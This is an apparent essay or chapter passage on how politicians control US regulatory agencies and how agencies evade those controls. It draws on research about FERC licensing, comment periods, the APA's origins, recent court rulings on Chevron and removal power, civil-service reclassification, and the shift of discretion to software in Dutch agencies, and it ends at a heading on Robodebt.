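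A court's objection may also only delay a policy. In *State Farm*, Justice White told a colleague in a private note that he wanted a better explanation from the agency and did not object to the result. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that an agency doesn't need stronger reasons to reverse a policy than it needed to adopt it. A determined administration can therefore often get the policy it wants by redoing the work, if it stays in office long enough.

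Judges' own politics also affect how much discretion agencies have. Wiseman and Wright cite a study by Barnett, Boyd and Walker of 1,381 appeals court opinions from 2003 to 2013. The most conservative panels accepted liberal agencies' interpretations of statutes 66 percent of the time when they applied *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that told courts to accept reasonable readings of ambiguous laws. When they did not apply it, they accepted the agencies' interpretations only 18 percent of the time. The gap probably overstates the precedent's effect, since judges who disliked an agency's reading could decide that *Chevron* did not apply. The Supreme Court has since overturned *Chevron*, and *Deference Realities* (2026) raises the possibility that such doctrines do not affect how often agencies win.

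## How agencies work around the controls

Agencies carry out most of their procedures themselves. Officials set the length of the comment period, decide which comments need an answer, and interpret the statute that imposes these duties. Potter (2014) calls this freedom *procedural discretion* in *Writing the Rules of the Game*. Officials can use it to gain more freedom over policy, for instance by taking comments while the legislators most likely to object are away.

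### Thirty years of hydropower licences

Dam licensing provides the closest long-run test of ex ante control. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has exclusive authority to license most hydroelectric projects that the federal government doesn't own (Templeton 2009). A licence sets conditions, such as how much water the operator must leave in the river for fish. About 2,000 projects operated under these licences in 1990, and many of the licences had fifty-year terms.

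Congress changed the conditions under which the Commission worked several times between 1960 and 1990:

| Year | Law | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | National Environmental Policy Act | Federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major decisions, and reasonable alternatives |
| 1972 | Clean Water Act | A state can block a licence by refusing to certify that the project meets its water standards |
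| 1977 | Department of Energy Organization Act | FERC replaced the Federal Power Commission |
| 1978 | Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act | Electricity companies must buy power from small producers, which encouraged new dams |
| 1986 | Electric Consumers Protection Act | The Commission must give fish, wildlife and recreation "equal consideration" with power |

Spence (1999), in *Managing Delegation Ex Ante*, analysed two sets of the Commission's licensing decisions from these three decades to test whether politicians' choices about an agency's structure and procedures influence its later decisions. Some of these controls noticeably changed the content of the decisions, but others did not. The structural controls designed to change what the agency wanted seem to have had larger and more lasting effects than the other structural controls. Procedural controls seem to have worked better when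 they made particular decisions more burdensome than when they did so for all decisions. The Commission also appears to have resisted political control, sometimes successfully.

Whether a procedure changes a decision can depend on which option it makes more work. Suppose an official has to decide whether a dam needs a fish ladder, and he would do up to three days of extra work to avoid requiring one. A compulsory environmental study takes five days whatever he decides, so he still leaves the ladder out. Now suppose he can skip the study, but must write detailed findings if he rejects a wildlife agency's advice to require a ladder. If the findings take four days, that is a day more than he is willing to work to avoid the ladder, so he requires it.

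Under a rule like this in the 1986 Act, the Commission must try to settle any disagreement with a wildlife agency's recommendation, and if it still rejects the recommendation, it must publish findings to justify itself. A study that every applicant needs can still change a decision by turning up new facts or giving opponents evidence for a lawsuit, but it can also delay the official without changing his choice.

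Changing what officials want affects more decisions than imposing a procedure does. A biologist who values fish will require the ladder even without the findings rule, and she will also favor fish on questions that no procedure covers. An engineer who follows the rule reluctantly has a reason to look for cases outside it. This is probably why Spence found that the controls on preferences lasted, and it supports the ally principle.

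Two other studies of the Commission found that statutes mattered a great deal. *Testing theories of agency behavior* (2001) covers 933 recommendations that fish and wildlife agencies made on 72 projects relicensed between 1980 and 1996. It found that the 1986 Act substantially changed the Commission's decisions, while the arrival of the Clinton administration had a mixed effect. Kosnik's *Balancing Environmental Protection and Energy Production in the Federal Hydropower Licensing Process* covers nearly 500 licences from 1983 to 2005 and found that legislative and institutional constraints were by far the largest influences.

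Presidents appoint the commissioners, so the mixed effect of a new president is slightly at odds with Spence's finding about preferences. But most of the staff stay under a new president, and they write the analysis that the commissioners read. A coalition that wants to change an agency's outlook for decades may need to influence whom the agency recruits as well as who leads it.

Studying one agency for thirty years lets a researcher compare what it did before and after each new law, while its task stays roughly the same. But public concern for rivers also grew during this period, and oil prices rose sharply in the 1970s, so the Commission might have changed some of its decisions without any new requirement. Grandy and Hiatt point out that state agencies can also place restrictions on a federal approval, so a stricter licence may reflect a state's wishes more than the Commission's.

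### Reading a duty narrowly

Spence described the Commission's resistance in a companion article of the same year, *Agency Discretion and the Dynamics of Procedural Reform*. The Commission read each new procedure narrowly, then used its remaining discretion to limit the procedure's effect.

An agency can avoid a procedural requirement by reading it narrowly, because statutes use general words and the agency is usually the first to define them. It can choose a definition that its existing practice satisfies and continue to issue decisions. Anyone who objects has to wait for a case, pay for a lawsuit and persuade judges that the definition is wrong.

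The Federal Power Act, for example, requires a project to fit a comprehensive plan for the waterway. In the 1980s the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission took the position that the whole record of the licensing case was the comprehensive plan. On this reading, the Commission could meet its duty to plan before deciding with little more than the case file it already had to keep, instead of drawing up a plan for the river and comparing each application with it.

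The Commission also wrote the regulations for settling its disputes with wildlife agencies under the 1986 Act. According to the *Committee on Hydroelectric Regulation* (1992), which covers the previous year, these regulations codified what the Commission was already doing. This is weaker evidence of evasion, because the Commission had had five years to adapt its practice to the Act. But it shows that an agency may be free to decide how far a new duty requires it to change.

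A narrow reading can greatly weaken a control without making it useless. Suppose wildlife agencies make 100 recommendations that the Commission would have rejected before the new law. The Commission reads the law narrowly enough to exclude 40. It accepts 30 of the remaining 60 and rejects the other 30 with carefully drafted findings. A researcher would correctly report that the law changed the Commission's decisions, but it changed fewer than a third of those its sponsors had in mind. Spence's findings that the controls worked and that the Commission resisted them are therefore compatible.

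### Guidance instead of rules

An agency can avoid notice and comment by issuing guidance. Suppose a statute requires factories to store a chemical at a "safe distance" from houses. The agency could propose a rule that sets the distance at 200 metres, take comments for two months, answer them, and defend the rule in court. Or it could instruct its inspectors, in a published memo, to treat anything under 200 metres as unsafe.

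The memo isn't legally binding, so the agency can issue it immediately. But a factory owner who ignores it can expect an inspection and perhaps a fine, so most owners will move their tanks. An owner who wants to dispute the distance may have to wait to be fined before challenging it. By the time anyone complains to Congress, the policy is already in force.

The memo is less secure than a rule because the agency's next head can withdraw it as quickly as the last one issued it, and a court may give it less weight. Guidance therefore works better for policies that officials want soon than for those they want to outlast the current government. Factory owners may also welcome guidance because they need to know what "safe" means. Asimow found that California agencies largely stopped issuing lawful guidance once it required full procedures, which suggests that such requirements can deprive people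 of useful advice.

Agencies can also issue binding rules without taking comments first. *Strategic Avoidance and Rulemaking Procedures* cites a 2012 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. According to the report, agencies issued 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules without notice and comment. They claimed "good cause", a legal exemption for cases such as emergencies, for 77 percent of those major rules and 61 percent of those other rules, or about 27 percent of all rules in each group.

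These figures show that agencies use the exemption routinely, but not how often they abuse it. Agencies sometimes have good reason to skip public comment, such as when they must close a stretch of water after an accident or when a rule only copies a figure from a statute. To identify evasion, a researcher would have to show that, among otherwise similar rules, agencies claim good cause more often when they expect opposition.

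### Choosing when to publish

Agencies also have considerable control over the timetable when they do take comments. The Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum comment period. A 1993 executive order recommends at least 60 days in most cases, but agencies don't follow it closely. In Potter's collection of 5,090 rules that 24 agencies proposed from 2000 to 2010, comment periods ranged from 6 to 211 days and averaged 58.

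Potter argued that when an agency expects trouble from Congress, one way it protects a proposal is to allow more time for comments, so that supporters can organise. Legislators who want to stop the rule then have to confront all the groups that have publicly backed it. In 2011, for example, a senior EPA official told a House hearing that the agency had received over 800,000 comments in support of limits on mercury from power plants.

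The other way is to take comments during a congressional recess. Members are in their home districts and many of their staff are on holiday, so a group that complains may find nobody ready to act.

Potter tested both ideas by measuring how far each agency was from the political middle of Congress. She estimated an agency's politics from the legislators to whom its employees gave campaign money. She also allowed for the length of the rule and for lasting differences between agencies. The table compares an agency as close to Congress as any in the data with one as far away as any:

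| Difference when the agency is furthest from Congress | All proposed rules | Rules the White House reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the comment period | 3.2 days longer | 5.2 days longer |
| Share of the period that falls in a recess | 9.5 percentage points higher | 10.8 percentage points higher |

The difference in length is small. The longest rules had comment periods 18 days longer than the shortest, so agencies seem to set the period mainly by how much there is to read. The recess result is larger, since about 44 percent of the average comment period fell in a recess. But when Potter used cruder expert ratings of agencies' politics, the recess result was not statistically significant, while the length result remained significant.

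Potter's later book, *Bending the Rules* (2019), uses about 11,000 rules proposed from 1995 to 2014. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, an interview with her about the book, one finding is that agencies keep rulemaking periods short when interest groups put them under pressure. This is consistent with the longer comment periods in the dissertation if an agency allows more time when the groups support it and less when they oppose it. But either a long or a short period could then count as strategic, so a fair test requires establishing the groups' positions before looking at the length of the period.

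Agencies can also change the pace of rulemaking. In *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, Potter reports that rules from 150 federal bureaus moved significantly more slowly when the president, Congress or the courts were more likely to object, and that the rules' complexity did not explain the delay. An agency that expects opposition can wait for its opponents to leave office, then finish the rule quickly while its allies are in power.

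An agency that can choose how long to wait may hold a proposal until politicians closer to its own position take office, which complicates the case for delay as a control. Suppose that, on a numerical policy scale, the House wants 2, the Senate wants 5 and the president wants 4. All three would agree to undo a move to 7, so an agency that wants 7 would do well to hold its proposal until after the next election. If the new president wants 8, he will veto any attempt to reverse the move.

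Delay can also be the president's idea. According to a Cato Institute review of Potter's book, officials held back an EPA rule until after the 2012 election. The rule would have raised petrol prices slightly. The White House said the timing was a coincidence, but seven administration officials confirmed that politics played a part. A slow rule may therefore reflect either political control or an agency's attempt to escape it.

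### Packaging a proposal

An agency can improve a proposal's chances by asking for more than it needs. In the 1960s the Federal Trade Commission required health warnings on cigarette packets and in cigarette advertisements. Congress wanted neither, according to the political scientist A. Lee Fritschler, whom Potter quotes. Congress temporarily took away the agency's power over cigarette advertising, but the warning on packets survived. If the agency had asked only for the warning on packets, Congress might have found it easier to refuse.

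Officials also choose how to describe a proposal and what to assume about its effects. In the 1990s, the Food and Drug Administration presented its tobacco proposal as a way to protect children, although most smoking-related illness occurs in long-term adult smokers. When the Department of Transportation analysed a rule on truck drivers' working hours, it assumed that drivers would sleep through their compulsory breaks.

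Potter also thinks that agencies use length to discourage scrutiny. Every proposed rule has a preamble that explains it. A typical preamble is about 6,300 words long, but the average is more than 10,100 for agencies that often face lawsuits. A busy congressional aide is unlikely to read all of that, so a longer preamble may help hide a controversial choice.

The law professor Bernard Bell, in a review of the book also titled *Bending the Rules*, offers a more innocent explanation for longer preambles. An agency that expects a lawsuit has to explain itself more fully to satisfy the court. It fits this explanation well that preambles grew when courts were active even if interest groups supported the agency. Bell also notes that an agency could hide a proposal more easily by writing an obscure summary. But summaries became only modestly harder to read when courts were active, and did not change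 significantly when the president or Congress was hostile.

Obscurity is also a poor defence against judges, who can't refuse a case for being tedious and will hear about the weak points from the agency's opponents. Bell suggests a way to tell the two motives apart. If agencies write longer preambles under a hostile Congress only when courts are also active, they are probably writing for the judges.

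Bell is persuasive about preambles, though he accepts that Potter's evidence on other tools is convincing. The timing of comment periods is better evidence of strategy, since courts don't require agencies to publish proposals in August. But Potter found these patterns across thousands of rules, so they don't show why an agency chose a particular date. They also don't show whether the tactics worked. About 84 percent of the proposals in the book's data became final rules, but many of these had no serious opponents.

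Comparing many agencies can show that a tactic is common, and following one agency for decades can show what happened to its policies, but it is hard to do both at once. Potter's dissertation left out FERC because it either proposed too few rules for her data or lacked a usable measure of its politics. FERC also decides licences one case at a time, and Bremer argues in *Making the Invisible Visible* that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to study such decisions the way Potter studied rules. Even the formal procedures for these decisions are hard to find.

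### What an agency's structure changes

A control can change an agency's average decision or the range of its decisions. Anderson and Potoski (2013), in *How Administrative Procedures Shape Agency Policy and Its Variability*, tested both in a draft paper on federal grants. They used awards to congressional districts from 1983 to the early 2000s. They compared agencies that are easy for politicians to influence with agencies that are more independent, for example because a board runs them. (Anderson and Potoski call these features procedures, but they are mostly structural controls.)

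Less independent agencies did not consistently send more money to districts whose representatives faced a close election or held a powerful post, as they should have if structure made agencies more obedient. But their spending varied less than that of more independent agencies, even after accounting for political and other factors that might explain the variation. Anderson and Potoski concluded that these controls narrow an agency's options without making it more responsive to individual politicians.

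A narrower range may be good or bad for the coalition. Suppose it wants each of two districts to get $10 million. A tightly controlled agency gives them $9 million and $11 million, while an independent one gives them $5 million and $15 million. If loss is the squared difference, as before, the average loss is 1 for the controlled agency and 25 for the independent one. Now suppose the districts need $5 million and $15 million, and the coalition would want to meet those needs if it knew them. The independent agency then causes no loss, and the controlled one causes an average loss of 16.

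The variation in grants can't show how much drift the controls prevented, because some of the variation may come from officials using their expertise. Also, the study measured whether agencies served individual legislators seeking re-election, not whether they kept to the bargain in the original statute. An agency that ignored those legislators may have been doing what the enacting coalition intended.

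Structure can also change how well a procedure works. For *Structure and Process*, Shapiro (2017) interviewed 16 people who worked on cost-benefit analysis and 16 who worked on environmental impact assessment, who together had conducted or reviewed more than a thousand analyses. Analysts who were independent of the officials in charge of a decision were more likely to challenge what those officials wanted. But they joined the process later, when there was less left to influence, and their distance from their colleagues may have limited their long-term effect on the agency's culture.

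This may help explain why the state administrators in Woods's survey did not associate required analysis with more political control. Analysts who work for the officials who want the rule may justify a choice those officials have already made, while those in a separate office may give an honest opinion too late. The people Shapiro interviewed clearly preferred independence. They may be right about individual decisions, but a coalition that wants to change an agency's preferences, as the most successful controls on FERC did, might do better to put the analysts in the same office as everyone else.

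## Controls against later governments

Measures that reduce bureaucratic drift can increase coalitional drift, in which later politicians move policy away from what an agency's founders wanted. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle raised this objection in 1989, in a commentary published alongside McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's article. Legislators keep an agency responsive through budgets, hearings and constituents' complaints. Legislators elected later inherit these tools and may use them to pursue different goals.

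The founders can guard against their successors by making the agency harder to influence. They can give its leaders long terms, forbid the president to dismiss them over policy, or fund the agency from fees instead of an annual budget. But these measures also weaken the founders' own influence, which leaves the agency's officials more room to drift.

### An independent commission and its founders

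Suppose a coalition wants the strictness of bank regulation to be 5 on a scale, and its opponents want 1. The coalition can give the job to a department whose head the president can dismiss at any time. The department does what the current government wants, so policy is at 5 while the coalition governs and at 1 while its opponents do. Alternatively, the coalition can create an independent commission whose members serve long terms and can ignore both sides, in which case the commissioners develop their own views and settle at 7.

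If the coalition's loss is the square of the distance from 5, its loss under the department is 0 in good years and 16 in bad years. Its loss under the commission is 4 every year.

| Share of years in which opponents govern | Average loss with the department | Average loss with the commission |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.6 | 4 |
| 25 percent | 4 | 4 |
| 50 percent | 8 | 4 |

The coalition should choose the commission if it expects its opponents to govern more than a quarter of the time. Its opponents can't move the commissioners to 1, but the coalition can't bring them back to 5 either. If the commissioners were likely to settle at 9, the coalition would lose 16 every year and would do better with the department unless it expected never to govern again.

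Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914 and allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". As the Supreme Court recounts in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a commissioner whom President Hoover had appointed, without giving a cause after Humphrey refused to resign. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt.

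The law had protected Humphrey, an FTC commissioner, from a hostile president. But his job security would have done little for anyone who had wanted a vigorous commission in 1914, because he had told newspapers that the FTC was "an instrument of oppression and disturbance and injury".

### What winners and losers ask for

Terry Moe, who had doubted that Congress controlled the FTC, gave a bleaker account in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). He started from *political uncertainty*, the fact that no group can count on staying in power. The groups that win a new statute know that their opponents may one day run the agency, so they constrain it with detailed instructions, deadlines and formal independence. This makes the agency less effective even while their allies run it, but they accept that because an effective agency would be dangerous under their opponents.

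The losers also help design the agency. Many people can block a bill in the American system, so the winners usually need some of the losers' votes. In Moe's account, the losers use this bargaining power to ask for arrangements that will hamper the agency, such as extra reviews or authority divided among several bodies.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, one of Moe's cases, has controls of this kind. Unions wanted the Labor Department to set safety standards, inspect workplaces and decide disputes. Business groups wanted to give some of these jobs to separate boards. Under the compromise, the department sets and enforces the standards, but a commission independent of the Secretary of Labor hears employers' appeals, including those against fines, and a research institute outside the department studies the hazards.

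Moe's argument complicates the theory of deck-stacking, because a burdensome procedure may come from the coalition's opponents. Researchers can't tell whom a procedure was meant to help from the statute alone. They also need evidence of who proposed each provision and who resisted it. Without that evidence, Moe's account is too easy to confirm, since almost any awkward feature could be explained either as the winners protecting the agency from later governments or as the losers trying to make it fail.

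### Structures that reduce both kinds of drift

In *Organizational Design and Political Control of Administrative Agencies* (1992), the law professor Jonathan Macey replied that a coalition can sometimes avoid the trade-off by choosing a structure that reduces both kinds of drift. An important choice is whether an agency will regulate one industry or several. Officials who regulate a single industry depend on it for information and political support, and perhaps for their next jobs. If the coalition wanted to help that industry, this dependence keeps the officials' decisions close to what the coalition agreed. The industry also has good reason to defend the agency against later politicians.

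In the banking example, suppose the commission depends on a group that likes the original bargain, which keeps the commissioners at 5.5 instead of 7. The coalition's loss is then 0.25 whoever governs. The coalition does better with the commission than with the department even if its opponents govern just 2 percent of the time.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission shows how durable such a structure can be. Congress created it in 1974 to oversee futures markets, where people trade contracts for later delivery of goods such as wheat. Futures trading has since spread to interest rates and shares, which has led to repeated proposals to merge the commission with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The merger has never happened, partly because the futures industry and the congressional agriculture committees have wanted a separate regulator.

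But a durable agency doesn't guarantee a durable policy, because an industry that helps preserve an agency may also push it beyond what the coalition agreed. Macey's solution is also less useful for a law that benefits a large and unorganised group, such as people who breathe city air. A coalition can therefore escape Horn and Shepsle's trade-off only if it has a well-organised ally that shares its aims.

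### The origins of the Administrative Procedure Act

McNollgast (1999), in *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act*, argued that fear of later governments explains the APA, the main American statute on agency procedure. Roosevelt's New Deal created many agencies in the 1930s to regulate the economy. New Deal Democrats opposed general limits on these agencies for a decade, but accepted the APA in 1946. According to McNollgast, they changed their minds because they expected to lose power and wanted to protect their policies from a Republican president.

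The argument rests on a simple model of what procedures cost an agency. The cost of making a rule *R* is

*C*(*R*) = *K*(*P*) + *f*(|*R* − *R*₀|, *P*)

where *R*₀ is the policy in the original bargain and *P* is the complexity of the procedures. The first term is a cost that the agency pays for any rule, even one that follows the bargain exactly. The second grows as the rule moves further from the bargain, because a larger departure is harder to justify to a court.

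In an invented example, the New Deal policy is at 8 on a scale and a new Republican agency head wants 2. His loss is the square of the policy's distance from 2, and procedures add 6 to that loss for every unit he moves the policy away from 8. He stops at 5, because moving further would add more to his loss through procedures than it would remove by bringing the policy closer to 2. Without procedures he would move it to 2, and if they added 12 per unit he would leave it at 8. A Democratic head who wants 8 never incurs this penalty but still bears the burden of following the procedures. Procedures are therefore only a burden to New Deal Democrats who expect to choose every agency head, and become useful once they expect a Republican to choose some of the heads.

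Early in the New Deal, Democrats had large majorities in Congress and a president who agreed with them, but they faced hostile judges. Courts issued more than 1,600 injunctions against New Deal laws within two years of Roosevelt's inauguration. In 1940 Republicans and many southern Democrats passed the Walter-Logan bill, which would have given courts much more power over agencies, but Roosevelt vetoed it. The bill would have applied mainly to New Deal agencies, because it exempted most agencies that existed before 1933.

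By 1946 Roosevelt was dead, and the Democrats faced a serious risk of losing Congress that year and the presidency in 1948. Roosevelt had appointed eight of the nine Supreme Court justices and 184 lower-court judges, so court review now seemed likely to protect the New Deal. The Administrative Procedure Act was a compromise. It gave conservatives strict procedures for cases against particular companies and people, but kept the procedures for making rules light, as the New Dealers wanted.

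Congress did not record its members' votes on the APA, so McNollgast used the votes on the Walter-Logan bill to test whether economic policy influenced legislators' views on procedure:

| House vote in 1940 | Northern Democrats, for and against | Southern Democrats, for and against | Republicans, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the bill | 45–71 | 84–21 | 151–2 |
| Override the veto | 12–93 | 27–30 | 114–2 |

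A member's general record on economic policy strongly predicted support for the bill, even among Democrats from the same region. This is good evidence that legislators saw administrative procedure as part of the fight over the New Deal. It is much weaker evidence about why the Democrats switched in 1946, because the vote was earlier, on a stricter bill, and took place when they still held the presidency.

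The study also tried to measure members' concern for individual rights, and found that this measure did not significantly predict their support. But the measure was based on voting patterns that mainly reflected the division between North and South over civil rights. A senator could oppose civil rights for Black Americans and still care a great deal about fair hearings for businesses, so the result is weak evidence about whether legislators sincerely wanted fair procedures.

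The law professors Walter Gellhorn and Kenneth Culp Davis offered a simpler account. They argued that the APA caused little controversy because it largely wrote down what courts and agencies already did. McNollgast replies that this doesn't explain why such an uncontroversial reform took ten years. But the delay may have had other causes. Roosevelt vetoed the Walter-Logan bill partly because a committee he had asked for was still studying the problem. The country then entered the Second World War, and nobody introduced a bill on the subject in 1942 or 1943.

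The Republicans' support is also puzzling, since they were agreeing to restrict a president they hoped to elect. McNollgast suggests that they couldn't be sure of winning, and that if they did win, they would probably control Congress too and could repeal New Deal laws directly. In the meantime, the Act would slow down any further regulation by Democrats. This is plausible, but the theory can then explain support from both the party that expected to lose power and the party that expected to gain it. Letters or party records in which New Dealers discussed the coming elections would be better evidence of their motives.

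The Democrats lost Congress in 1946, but President Truman won in 1948. In McNollgast's view, no president hostile to the New Deal took office until Ronald Reagan in 1981. The courts then blocked some of his administration's attempts to undo regulations, as in the airbag case. The APA therefore protected existing policy against a later government, though much of that policy dated from long after 1946.

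### Loper Bright and the power to interpret statutes

One clause of the APA requires courts to decide questions of law, including what statutes mean. McNollgast argues that this suited the New Dealers because a Republican agency head couldn't undermine a programme just by announcing a new reading of its statute. *Chevron*, the 1984 Supreme Court decision on ambiguous statutes, shifted much of this power to agencies. The economist Linda Cohen and the law professor Matthew Spitzer gave a political explanation for this decision too. In their account, judges appointed by President Carter were obstructing Reagan's agencies in the lower courts, and the more conservative Supreme Court sided with the agencies.

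The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024). Fishing companies had challenged a rule that could make them pay for government-approved monitors on their boats. The Court held that the APA requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may consider the agency's view and Congress can still give an agency discretion explicitly. The Court reached this result by reinterpreting the 1946 clause, without any change to the Act by Congress.

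The decision gives some protection to coalitions that feared a future president, because that president's agencies can no longer expect courts to accept a new reading of a law merely because it is reasonable. But if a coalition left a law vague between 1984 and 2024 so that an expert agency could fill in the details, judges may now fill them in instead.

*Loper Bright* also shows a weakness in the strategy that McNollgast attributes to the New Dealers. They gave power to the courts when Roosevelt's appointees filled them, but the clause outlasted those judges. By 2024, when the clause was 78 years old, Republican presidents had appointed all six justices in the majority.

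### Slaughter and the power to dismiss commissioners

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them in office was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but didn't accuse them of any of the failings listed in the statute. Slaughter sued, and a district judge ordered the government to let her do her job, but the Supreme Court suspended that order. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for the president by six votes to three and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

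The president first ignored the limit on dismissing the agency's leaders, and the Court then held that the limit was unconstitutional. It reasoned that an agency that exercises executive power must answer to the president, so he must be able to dismiss its leaders at will. Congress can't reverse this ruling with an ordinary statute, although it could reverse *Loper Bright* by amending the APA.

The Supreme Court majority argued, much as Horn and Shepsle did, that independence from the president may make an agency more obedient to Congress, which can still influence it through budgets and hearings. The opinion quotes a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, who wrote that such insulation tends to increase Congress's authority. The FTC's retreat under congressional sanctions after 1979 supports this. But a coalition may prefer an agency that answers mainly to Congress,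 especially if it expects to lose the presidency first.

In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor describes how heavily Congress had relied on the old rule. Within weeks of *Humphrey's Executor*, the House added similar protection to the bill that created the National Labor Relations Board. Many agencies also have members from both parties who serve long, staggered or fixed terms. These arrangements are much weaker if a president can dismiss everyone from the other party. Sotomayor expects dozens of commissions to come under presidential control, including the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses dams.

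The ruling may leave later presidents with powers that Congress would not have given them directly. The majority noted that in earlier cases the Court had struck down only the protection from dismissal and left the rest of the statute in force. If the Court keeps doing so, the FTC will still enforce about 80 statutes, but without the independence that persuaded some legislators to grant it those powers. Coalitions that distrust future presidents now have more reason to write detailed statutes or to delegate less.

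The Court left open whether some bodies can keep their protection, particularly the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the justices voted 5–4 to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in her job while lower courts consider her case.

### Reclassifying career civil servants

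Protection for career staff can preserve a policy after an agency's leaders change. Most civil servants have a statutory right to appeal if the government fires them, but presidents can exclude certain posts that influence policy. In October 2020 President Trump issued an order to move career officials into a new category, Schedule F, with much weaker protection. His administration did not have time to carry it out, as The Spokesman-Review reports in *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 senior federal workers*, and President Biden cancelled the order soon after he took office.

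The Biden administration tried to prevent a repeat. In 2024 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, issued a rule that limited the exception to political appointees. But a later government can replace a rule without asking Congress. The office did so in February 2026, creating a category called Schedule Policy/Career. Black Enterprise's *Trump Administration Reclassifies 50,000 Federal Employees* (2026) explains that officials in this category can't appeal dismissals, demotions or suspensions to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

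Trump signed an order on 3 June 2026 to move about 8,000 posts into Schedule Policy/Career, far fewer than the 50,000 his administration had once estimated. The posts include those of regulation writers, programme managers and lawyers who help set policy, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career*. Agencies had one week to make the changes, according to Wagner's *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (2026).

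The administration says it needs officials who will carry out the president's lawful policies, and that it won't dismiss people for their political views. Its argument is essentially about bureaucratic drift, since a career official who opposes a policy may delay or weaken it. Critics fear that officials will be too frightened to report misconduct and the government will replace experts with loyalists. The change may also increase coalitional drift. An official who insists that a regulation follow a 1977 statute could be obstructing the president or defending the bargain behind the law, and a president who wants a different policy has little reason to distinguish the two.

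Biden's rule did not stop the change, but the steps needed to replace it caused some delay. Trump ordered work on the plan on his first day back in office in January 2025, and more than sixteen months passed before he moved any posts. Delay had defeated his first attempt, which came only three months before the end of his term, but it protected the civil service much less when he had four years.

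The courts could still reverse the reclassification. FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order* describes two lawsuits that were active in June. The category may also grow. Officials said in June that they had no plans to add more posts, but *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (Heckman, 2026) reports that by August the State Department was looking for others to convert. Employees outside the category keep their right to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but Sotomayor's dissent lists the board among the bodies whose members may now lose their own protection from dismissal.

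### Removing a control without a new law

None of these changes required a vote in Congress:

| Control or doctrine | Who removed or weakened it | How | How Congress could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chevron* deference | The Supreme Court | It reinterpreted the APA and overruled a precedent | Amend the APA |
| Protection of FTC commissioners | President Trump and the Supreme Court | He dismissed commissioners, and the Court held the protection unconstitutional | Reduce the agency's powers, or propose a constitutional amendment |
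| Job protection for about 8,000 career posts | President Trump and the Office of Personnel Management | They replaced a rule and issued an executive order | Narrow the exception in civil service law |

McNollgast reasoned that, with the APA in place, Republicans could repeal New Deal policies only if they won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. That may be true of open repeal, but removing the controls that protect a policy is easier. As in the spatial model, a president who gains from their removal can veto an attempt to restore them.

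These cases can't show how long a typical control lasts, because in each one a control or doctrine fell. Notice and comment has survived since 1946, and the FTC's protection from dismissal lasted for more than a century. But Gersen notes that governments often abolish or reorganise agencies, despite a common belief that agencies last forever.

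## What happened when software replaced officials' discretion

Weaker job protection makes officials easier to direct, but software can remove most of them from the decision. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced this change in two Dutch agencies and argued that discretion had passed from the officials to the software's designers.

### From caseworkers to system designers

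In a *street-level bureaucracy*, officials deal with the public and judge each case. In a *screen-level bureaucracy*, they enter the facts on fixed electronic forms, and the software proposes or makes the decision. In a *system-level bureaucracy*, the software decides routine cases alone, and the remaining staff maintain it, answer questions and handle objections.

| Stage | Student grants | Speeding fines |
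|---|---|---|
| Street-level | Officials judged whether each applicant was gifted and poor enough | A police officer chose between a warning and a ticket, and a prosecutor or judge could look at the case again |
| Screen-level | Officials approved the computer's proposals, and after 1986 clerks only typed in forms | From 1990, police staff entered data from roadside cameras and a central computer issued the fines |
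| System-level | Applicants enter their own data, and staff develop the software | Staff improve the computer networks and link them together |

The old system could be arbitrary. Grant officials might give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department sometimes turned down students he had seen arrive by car. Software can't see how a student arrived, but it also ignores facts that ought to matter. A Dutch prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing, but the new system did not allow this.

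Software suits laws with an if/then structure better than laws that require an official to weigh several interests. But even an if/then law contains vague terms, and somebody must define them before the program can run. For example, the designers of the Dutch student finance system had to interpret the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation.

Suppose 1,000 officials decide 100 cases each, and 20 of them misread the statute, so 2,000 of the 100,000 decisions are wrong. If the agency instead picks one of the 1,000 at random to write a program that decides every case, there is a 2 percent chance that all 100,000 decisions will be wrong, and the expected number of errors is still 2,000. Legislators now have one rule to check instead of 1,000 officials, which should make a departure from the statute easier to find. But if nobody outside the agency can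 see the rule, the program can repeat an error until enough people complain.

Automation may also reduce errors. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions improved strongly when software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred when software supported only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily.

Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed legal rules. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) later wrote that organisations which once employed huge numbers of street-level officials are now better described as system-level bureaucracies.

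### How Robodebt calculated a debt

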